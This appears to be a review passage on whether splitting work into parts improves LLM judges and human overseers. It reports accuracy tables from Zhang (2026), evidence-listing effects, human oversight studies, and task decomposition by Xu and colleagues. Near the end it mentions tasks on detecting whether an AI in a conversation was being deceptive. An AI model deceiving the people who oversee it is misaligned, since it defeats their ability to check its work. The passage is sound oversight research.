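Several recent experiments tested whether judges do better when they split the work into parts. In Zhang (2026), *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, language models compared answers with a correct reference text. They judged each answer as a whole, claim by claim, or by splitting the reference and checking whether the answer covered each piece. The table shows how often their verdicts were right on two sets of questions.

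| Judge | ASQA, claim by claim | ASQA, whole answer | ASQA, reference split | TruthfulQA, claim by claim | TruthfulQA, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | – | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 96.3% | 93.0% |

Half of the ASQA answers left out about half of the reference's content. Every claim in such an answer can be true, so a judge who checks only those claims has no reason to notice what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it checked each answer claim by claim, and 87% when it split the reference instead. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA were mostly popular misconceptions, which contradict the reference and are easy to catch by checking each claim.

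Splitting the reference won't help someone oversee an answer to a question that nobody else can answer, because no reference exists. The ASQA result also depends on treating omissions as mistakes. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by a looser standard, judging claim by claim was more accurate for every model than judging the whole answer.

Separating the evidence can also change which verdicts a judge tends to give without improving its judgment. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), model judges often declared a claim supported or refuted when the evidence conflicted. Listing the evidence on each side first roughly halved this error. It removed 17 of these unjustified verdicts but added 11 unjustified verdicts of "conflicting".

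People show a similar pattern. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who saw a list of a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

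Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They had GPT-5-mini split the questions it was least confident about into subtasks. People answered the subtasks it was unsure about, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual questions that require a search. Each set contained at most about 30 questions, and the academic set only about 15, so its 18-point gain amounts to no more than about three questions.

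Splitting the task didn't improve accuracy on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this is because the model based the subtasks on the topic of each conversation, and none of the subtasks involved judging whether the AI in it was being deceptive. People could therefore have answered every subtask correctly without considering deception.
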